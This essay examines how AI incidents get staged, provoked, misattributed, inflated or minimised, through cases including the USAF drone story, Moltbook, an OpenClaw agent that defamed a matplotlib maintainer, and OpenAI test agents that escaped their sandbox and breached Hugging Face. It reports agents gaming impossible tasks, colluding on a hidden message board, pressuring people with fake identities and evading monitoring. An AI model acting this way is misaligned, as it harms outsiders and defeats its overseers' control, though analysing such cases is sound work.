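# Who would gain from staging or inflating an AI incident

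## What counts as staging or inflating an AI incident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from this definition. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, though in ordinary speech people call both incidents.

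Most people learn of an AI incident from someone's account of it, such as a company's blog post or a news story, and some people would benefit from a false or exaggerated account. In August 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote about that summer's reports of AI agents "going rogue" and noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a public stunt to show off the developers' new tools. "Stunt" can mean that the event never happened, that someone deliberately got the AI to do it, or only that reports exaggerated a small event. These accusations need different evidence, so each needs its own name.

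### Agents and safety evaluations

Most of the disputed stories concern AI agents, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes as models connected to tools and designed to act on their own across many steps. A language model only writes text, but an agent also has software that reads this text and carries out any commands in it, such as opening a page, running a program or deleting a folder. The software returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls this software a scaffold and calls the outside functions tools. The loop can run for thousands of steps without a person approving any of them.

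A safety evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, often before its public release. The tester gives the agent a task in a controlled environment and examines the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which the institute tested seven models over 122 runs in total. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or actions, were off.

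Testers switch the filter off because, with it on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the filter hid it. An attacker who got round the filter could use the model's full skill, which is what testers want to measure. OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason for leaving its production classifiers out of the evaluation from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Results from such tests are a poor guide to what ordinary customers will encounter, and a suspicious reader can fairly ask how much of the behaviour the testers caused themselves.

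### Five forms and one hospital

In an invented case, a hospital rents an agent from a software firm, which built it on a model from a developer (a company that trains frontier AI models). The hospital's IT office asks the agent to clear duplicate scans off a full server. Overnight the agent deletes 40,000 files, including several thousand that were not duplicates. Staff restore them from backup over two days and postpone some appointments.

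The agent had simply treated matching file names as matching files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, found that most incidents with real-world harm likewise had no attacker. The agent did its task and missed an ordinary hazard. The hospital could still truthfully make a rogue-AI claim, meaning a claim that an AI system did harm, or tried to, that nobody directed it to do. The term includes mistakes, though many listeners will take it to mean that the AI rebelled.

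The same night's work looks different under each of the five forms.

| Form | Definition | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | People invent an event, or secretly carry it out, and present it as the act of an AI system | A technician deletes the scans himself and reports that the agent did it |
| Provoked | People set up or instruct real AI behaviour, then present it as spontaneous | Someone tells the agent to empty the server and leaves the instruction out of the story |
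| Misattributed | People blame a real event on an AI system when a human did it, or on the wrong AI system or company | An administrator's typing error wiped the scans; or the agent did it, and the newspapers name the wrong developer |
| Inflated | An account overstates the severity, autonomy or novelty of a real event | The mix-up over duplicates becomes an AI that "turned on" patients |
| Minimised | Someone hides, delays or understates a real event | The software firm calls it a storage fault, or the hospital mentions it eight months later |

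Staging or provoking an incident requires someone to know the truth and conceal it. Misattribution, inflation and minimising can come from haste or an honest mistake, so an inaccurate account does not prove that anyone lied. One incident can also involve several of these forms. For example, the software firm might play down the deletion while a competitor exaggerates it.

The line is least clear for provoked incidents, because every safety evaluation is literally a set-up. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, 19 times in all. In the worst case, it created fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. AISI reported the conditions along with the behaviour. It had chosen to allow internet access, it had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs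 a faulty task prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. AISI said the faulty prompt does not explain everything, since some agents went outside the task with all the instructions they needed. Readers can weigh the behaviour against these conditions because AISI disclosed them. If it had reported only the behaviour, the same runs would have counted as a provoked incident.

Disclosure helps only if someone can tell how much the conditions mattered. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims of AI "scheming" with the old effort to show that apes can learn language. It recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid describing AI in mental terms without justification. In the hospital's case, a control means running the agent on a copy of the server twice, once with the suspect instruction and once without it. *Replication of Agentic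 Security Events* similarly pairs each rebuilt incident with a version that lacks only the blamed cause. It reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications, and agents on five current models rarely caused harm once the blamed cause was removed. The warning about mental terms is more relevant to inflation, because the same command can be described as "the agent deleted files with matching names" or "the agent decided to destroy the archive".

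### The records an incident leaves

The transcript is the fullest record, holding an agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. At the hospital it would contain the IT office's request, any other instruction that reached the agent, the file list, the text in which the model compared names, and the delete commands. The inputs matter most for spotting a provoked incident. People use the reasoning text to judge intent, which often appears there before any outward action reflects it, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning that produces a model's actions, so a sinister sentence in a transcript is only a clue.

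Who holds the transcript depends on where the agent runs. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, places the traces on the user's device, on the server that provides the service, or on both. The software firm in the example would probably have the best copy. In a different example, from *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the firm that deployed the system can collect prompts, tool-call traces and serving logs, but needs the developer to access the model itself. The deployer's copy can also be incomplete. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply, and systems made of many agents are even harder to reconstruct. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control, but an agent that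 tidies a file server may well not count as high-risk.

If the hospital had downloaded a free model and run it on its own machines, no outside company would have a copy of the records. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of three popular programs for running models locally, recommends that their makers add a standard log and link its entries cryptographically, so that later tampering would show. Without such protection, anyone relying on the log has to trust whoever keeps it.

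Provider logs are the records of the company that runs the model: accounts, requests, outputs and the compute used (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run). They can expire. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a hospital speaks up after eight months, the text of the requests may be gone. Billing records, which *FALC* says providers typically retain, might still show that an account used the model heavily that night, but not what for.

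Even complete provider logs cover only one side of what happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the model's vendor sees the calls that reach its own service but not the agent's tools or outside actions, while an investigator watching the agent from outside cannot see the calls or the account behind them. Neither can trace the agent to its owner without the other's help. The paper proposes that the investigator place distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the vendor to search its logs for that text. This works only if the agent is still running.

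Victim logs come from the organisation that suffered the harm, and they are useful because they are independent of the provider. A developer that wanted to hide the deletion could not edit the hospital's server log or backups. In the staged version, though, the suspect works for the hospital, so the hospital's logs are the ones to doubt.

Third parties outside the quarrel may also hold records. The host that rents the software firm its servers would have some, and a payment firm would have an entry if the agent had bought anything, which in this case it had not. Other incidents leave more records. OpenAI lists four accounts on four outside services that its agents got into during the Hugging Face intrusion, besides public code-paste and screenshot sites, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) names a customer of the cloud host Modal Labs among those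 reached. After the AISI exercise, GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. That confirmation is hard to dismiss because GitHub does not depend on AISI for its records. But a platform's records show what an account did and when, and they seldom settle whether a model or a person was behind it.

### Three questions for every suspect

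Governments, rival companies, a developer's leaders, its individual employees and campaigners for a pause (a halt or agreed slowdown in the training of more capable models) all have some conceivable interest in a false or exaggerated incident. The same three questions apply to each of them:

1. What would it gain, and from which of the five forms?
2. What evidence could it produce?
3. Who could contradict it?

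The first question is what the suspect would gain from the particular form of staging or inflation, because different forms bring different benefits. A developer might like a reputation for powerful models and still fear the lawsuits that follow a real break-in. The second question is which records the suspect controls. A developer has its own provider logs, whereas a campaign group normally has none and would have to get its evidence from someone else. The third question is whether the people who hold the other records would have a reason to look at them and the freedom to speak.

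### The drone that "killed" its operator

An AI incident can be inflated without anyone planning it, as a story from 2023 shows. In late May of that year Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* quotes the society's summary of his talk at length. According to the summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final yes or no. When the human said no, the drone "killed the operator". The trainers then took points away for that, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

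The press picked the summary up on 1 June. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* compares headlines from Vice, Insider and Fox News, all of which mention a simulation. Vice added "goes rogue", and Fox wrote that the simulation killed the operator, without quotation marks to signal that nobody had died. According to the update log in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, Vice put quotation marks around "kills" at 8:37 that evening. It changed the article at 12:55 the next morning after the Air Force's denial, and again at 7:30 after the society passed on a correction from Hamilton. By then the story was spreading without its caveats. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation...*, traced an Instagram video posted on 2 June in which the drone "had a mind of its own".

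Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had conducted no such tests and that the colonel had been recounting a hypothetical thought experiment. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke", that the idea came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Hamilton, as quoted, had already presented a hypothetical as a test ("we were training it in simulation"), which was the larger change to the story. Headline writers then presented the test as a rebellion. The case fits the definition of an inflated incident a little loosely, since the only real event was a talk.

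The first of the three questions turns up very little in this case. Vice got tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, but the colonel got ridicule. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga...* (2023), took the colonel's remarks to be an imprecise attempt to make a point about AI safety. The only evidence was the colonel's account. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* pointed out that he had not made clear what kind of simulation it was or which program had gone wrong, and those gaps should have made everyone more cautious.

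The third question is uncomfortable because only the Air Force could contradict the story, and it had every reason to do so. The War Zone doubted that a headquarters press office would necessarily know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Channel 4, which had no access to internal documents, found no evidence that the simulation took place and strong evidence that it did not. That verdict seems right, and it rests mainly on the source having withdrawn his claim. Gizmodo admitted that the denial could also be read as a cover-up but saw no real reason to think so. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the retractions came quickly but the damage was done, because people who already distrusted the military on AI concluded that the simulation could have happened.

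## How have false rogue-AI stories been exposed so far?

The Air Force drone story collapsed because the man who told it retracted it. Nobody could do the same for the stories about Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a person give a language model its own accounts, memory and timetable. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents claiming to be conscious, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, discussing a language humans could not read and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The posts hurt nobody, but they spread because readers took them as a preview of what AI systems do when left alone together, which assumes that AI systems wrote them unprompted.

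### Seventeen thousand owners

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz, browsing Moltbook like ordinary visitors, found a key in the site's code that opened its whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how many agents one person could register or check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post under an agent's name. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

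The ownership figure is reliable because it comes from the site's own records. It doesn't fully support Nagli's conclusion, though, since a person who owns 88 agents may still let them write what they like. The stronger finding is that outsiders could edit any post, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one. As a result, nobody can be sure who wrote a given Moltbook post from those first days.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, looked for the posts behind several of the most viral screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the site. This is the clearest evidence of outright staging in the affair, but it comes second-hand, from a summary in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026).

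### Sorting agents by their timing

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate agents that posted on their own from those prompted by their owners, using 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first fourteen days. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Its posts should therefore come at fairly even intervals unless someone interferes, for example by telling it to post immediately.

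Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of about 0.1. An agent with gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 30 minutes and 15 hours also has an average gap of about four hours, but its coefficient is above 1.5. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. Li excluded comments because agents often comment in reaction to something and not on schedule.

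Only 9,838 agents, 17.6% of the total, had posted the five times needed for a score. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as undecided. Li then searched by keyword for the first post on each of six viral themes, looked up its author's score, and compared how common the theme was before the site's security shutdown and after its restart on 3 February.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in share of posts after the restart | Li's verdict |
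|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Undecided | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be scored | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Could not be scored | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

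Li's headline result, that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent, is true, but two of the six first posters had no score and a third fell in the undecided range. That third poster wrote the first anti-human manifesto, the theme closest to a rogue-AI claim. Li attributes the manifestos to humans mainly because their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart, but their share would also have fallen if they were a passing fashion.

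The restart was also the main test of the timing method. The site had reset every agent's login, so each owner had to reconnect by hand, and Li expected people who were actively steering their agents to do so first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. But an owner who notices an outage quickly may still let the agent write its own posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the opposite, that heartbeat-driven agents came back before the human operators, which is hard to reconcile with a reset that locked everyone out.

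The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li says it lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. (The 44-hour figure would be right if the outage began on 1 February, the date in the paper's introduction.) Any agent that posted both before and after the outage has one very long gap in its record. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 has a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced even if its owner only logged it back in. The procedure Li describes discards only gaps of under a second. If the outage stayed in the data, it explains some of the irregularity among the agents that came back early.

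Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known in advance to be prompted or unprompted, so the method's error rate is unknown. Neither promotional wording nor the owner's profile was associated with an agent's timing. Li interprets this to mean that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but some of them may not capture it at all. Li did the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

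Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no outside analysis can settle whether an agent came up with a single post by itself. Its owner could have privately told it to write on that subject, in that style, at about that time, and the post would look identical. Timing helps only when an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could have typed an instruction, in which case it probably acted alone.

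Their argument applies to regular posters as well. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), humans write the files that define each Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose file told it to preach the end of humanity could post every four hours and score as autonomous, even though its owner had prompted those posts. Li's study is a good reason to doubt the viral stories, but it does not establish who wrote them, and nobody knows who wrote most of the posts.

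At least some of the most prominent accounts were not acting independently. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 646 anti-human posts among 137,485 (0.47%) and 13,644 posts friendly to humans. But the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all appeals that the researchers class as manipulation, including one called "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains". Three of the four came from accounts named EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan.

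The same three accounts turn up in Li's data. They and a fourth account wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than the average account's, which Li admits could point to several operators. The upvote counts are suspect too. The top post had more than 730,000 upvotes, but Zhang and colleagues counted 27,269 agents on the site, and another account had publicised a flaw in the voting system.

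### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The other famous case of that winter began in February, when an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, noticed a crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw users in the account's profile and judged that it was an OpenClaw agent.

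The Internet Governance Project, an academic policy group, suspected a developer. Before anyone had claimed the agent, the group wrote a sceptical essay calling a Wall Street Journal article on the case evidence of a public relations campaign by one AI company. The article carried a large picture of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The group asked whether a lab had built the blog for an experiment and whether Shambaugh was part of it, but gave no evidence for either. Anyone could check that matplotlib was a real project and that the blog was public. The group also asked a better question, whether humans had given the agent rules for blogging.

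Shambaugh investigated the agent himself. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the software was running by itself, though he wrote that its operator might still have ordered the attack. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Some readers then assumed that the underlying story was false too.

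The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's account as reprinted by the AI Incident Database, quotes the operator at length. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. By the operator's account, it ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of its activity. Provider logs would therefore be hard to use here, because each company's logs would be incomplete and tied to an account that nobody has identified.

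By this account, the operator had told the agent to keep a website, blog often and answer comments itself. Most of the messages were five or ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator denies commissioning the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the rest, but the message is full of slips, so the operator more likely left out a "not" than confessed.

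The operator also released the agent's "soul" file, which sets its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but also one not to be an asshole. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared.

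Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it in a chat window. The evidence for autonomy is that the long posts came too fast for a human to have researched and written by hand, that they read like AI prose, unlike the operator's own message, and that the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent an instruction at any point in the 59 hours, and may have made up the soul file.

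These odds seem reasonable, though the evidence bears mostly on the 5%. Round-the-clock activity makes a human author very unlikely, but a one-line order to the agent would leave no trace on GitHub. The operator's upload to the agent's blog proves control of the account but doesn't show what the operator had typed to the agent. The transcript would settle most of this, but only the operator could have had a complete copy.

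Shambaugh's support for the 5% includes a Tsinghua figure that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots, though he says this may include people who merely prompted their agents. The figure is Li's 54.8%, which is the share of scoreable agents with irregular timing, not a share of activity. Shambaugh's retelling therefore slightly overstates the evidence that the Moltbook story was inflated.

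### Collecting incidents from public posts

Both cases reached the public through posts that anyone could have written, and some researchers use such posts as data. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They had funding from AISI.

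The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more, and the researchers merged duplicates to get 698 separate incidents.

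Screenshots can be fabricated, but the researchers consider shared chat links safe from forgery because the link opens the conversation itself. For screenshots, they instructed the scoring model to judge whether the evidence was plausible and to mark down posts that looked like promotion, scams, memes or jokes. The model also had to give lower scores where the user's prompting could explain the behaviour. In unclear cases, it had to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error.

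These filters should remove a lot of rubbish. But the scoring model is given only what any reader of X can see, not the log behind a picture, so a plausible forgery would get through. The team tested the model on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. The test shows that the model scores posts much as experts do, but a good forgery could fool both the model and the experts.

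Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that some reports may be inauthentic and suggest contacting the people who posted them when more certainty is needed. They say they cannot verify one screenshot that appears to show Claude trying to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises it. They compare their collection to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a sudden rise is still worth investigating. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a grade that allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

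The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers mention more capable models, wider use of agents and changed reporting habits as possible causes. The last month also began just as Moltbook and the maintainer's case had made such stories popular. If more people were inventing or embellishing stories by then, the count would include any that got past the filters.

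The agent that attacked Shambaugh received the highest score, an 8. The researchers take the soul file to show that nobody designed the agent to behave this way, and they describe its conduct as outside its deployer's intentions. Both points rest on the word of an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their own part. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, is more careful and puts "allegedly" in its title for the incident.

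### Who made the fakes, and what they gained

Money is the best-documented motive. The largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues found on Moltbook posted the same text for minting a crypto token 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Li reports that one coin rose by 1,800% amid the excitement over machine sentience. Someone launched a coin named RATHBUN within an hour or two of the maintainer's story taking off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists unconnected to the agent launched it, and he is probably right, because people selling a coin need a popular story but do not have to invent it.

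Others wanted publicity. The marketing accounts that Stewart found behind viral screenshots presumably had something to sell. Moltbook gained from its figure of 1.5 million agents, although nobody has shown that its founder faked a post. The accounts that flooded the comments mostly picked posts only minutes old, where an early comment is easiest to see. If the operator in the maintainer's case was just curious, as they claimed, it may have involved neither money nor publicity.

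Nobody has traced any of these fakes to a government, a rival developer, a developer's employee or a campaigner for a pause. The Internet Governance Project's suspicion of a developer comes closest to such an accusation. Stewart's employer might have benefited from frightening screenshots, but he debunked them.

Most of the people involved are still anonymous, however, and those who were caught had been careless. They circulated pictures of posts that anyone could look up, or pasted the same text thousands of times. A hoaxer with more resources would be less likely to leave such traces, so the absence of governments and companies from this record is only weak evidence that they have never tried.

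## Was the 2026 Hugging Face attack staged or inflated?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody has traced the Moltbook fakes to a developer, but this claim came from the developer of the models involved. Critics soon called the announcement a publicity exercise. Outsiders can check this case better than they could check Moltbook, because both OpenAI and Hugging Face have records of the attack.

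### Who disclosed what, and when

The first disclosure, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on 16 July. It reported an intrusion into part of the company's production systems, detected earlier that week. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyze, was working with outside forensic specialists and had told law enforcement.

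The company blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not know which model powered it. It seems to have assumed that a person had launched the attack, since its post refers to an attacker who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or chosen an open model that had none. "Autonomous" at that stage meant that software took the thousands of steps by itself, though a criminal could still have started the attack.

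OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The table combines her dates with those in *OpenAIのAIはなぜHugging Faceを侵害したのか、詳細な調査結果を公表* (2026), Mynavi News' Japanese summary of OpenAI's technical report.

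| July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Agents' misuse makes an internal package server unstable; the security team treats this as an incident and rebuilds the server | |
| 8 | Agents in a new round of tests find another way to communicate | |
| 10 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet | |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its height | The intruder moves through internal systems |
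| 16 | | Publishes its disclosure, with the model unknown |
| 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data | |
| 19 | Monitoring flags unusual use of the package server's credentials | |
| 20 | Finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face | |
| 21 | Admits responsibility in public | |

NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* likewise reports that Hugging Face learned the source only in the week of the admission. OpenAI's marketing department therefore cannot have been the first to use the word "autonomous", however the company used it later.

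The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that academic researchers published in May. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that its 898 tasks come from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a known flaw and must build a working attack on that software. The designers block internet access except what an agent needs to install software packages. OpenAI supplied the packages through a server running Artifactory, and its agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that helped them escape the test environment.

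### What the critics alleged

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the affair "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He traces the messaging back to 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version as too dangerous. He thinks such warnings also imply that the technology is powerful enough to deserve large investments and privileged treatment from regulators. The law scholar Kate Klonick (2026) makes a related argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

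Thickstun accuses OpenAI of inflating the incident, not staging it. He accepts that the models broke in but objects to how OpenAI told the story. OpenAI's 21 July post gives him some support. Besides admitting the break-in, OpenAI included an AISI chart of how well recent models do in long hacking exercises, a claim that the incident shows these abilities work in the real world, and an invitation to security teams to apply for access to its models.

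Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the marketing theory "ridiculous", pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and the police were involved. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI planned the attack as an advertisement, but a weaker one to Thickstun, because a company can make use of an accident it never wanted.

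Other critics accused OpenAI of playing the event down. The post's headline said that OpenAI and Hugging Face would "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a commentary written for newsrooms, says OpenAI's failure was "initially spun as a sort of partnership". The headline did affect some coverage, since Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the two companies had announced "a new partnership". But the first paragraph of the post's body admits that OpenAI's models were responsible.

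The last accusation is that "rogue AI" was the wrong name for a human failure. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, points to an 11 September article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that blamed the breach on human decisions. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises the article for conservative readers. According to that summary, OpenAI's engineers disabled the safeguards, recognised that a model was exploiting the package server, and chose not to intervene, and the 1,200 agents were "one model run 1,200 times".

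The claim that engineers watched the attack and let it run would matter most if true, because it would mean they had in effect approved it. Forlini's reading of OpenAI's report contradicts it. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team had also removed leaked credentials, closed a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the server. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. This supports a charge of carelessness, which is still serious. Casper, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, judged the test "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

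### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR was not paid but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

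The investigators worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an improvised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning text. They used these to give preliminary answers to seven questions, including the order of events, how the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack.

On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, because the flaw they were given cannot be turned into an attack. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents on the package server and started leaving notes there. Over 50 agents had joined this message board within a few hours. Roughly 1,200 eventually used it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Redwood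 Research's edition of the report, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

The investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of starting the board, the agents already had a way to produce a passing answer for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answer, and went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, they could have handed in their answers and passed. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the agents took partial solutions for CyberGym, a different test.

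The investigation has limits, most of which its report acknowledges. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Higgins adds that it also did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, and concludes that readers should take the findings with a grain of salt.

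All the records came from OpenAI. After the investigators noted gaps in an earlier draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, but a small part of the relevant activity is still missing. They also don't know why a large share of two batches of agents stopped at the same point early on 12 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed thirty excerpts of original reasoning text, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and the rest appear as paraphrases. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. They admit that some of their judgment calls were affected by knowing a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.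 Investigators rarely disclose this, and the disclosure should increase readers' trust in the findings but make them more cautious about the report's tone.

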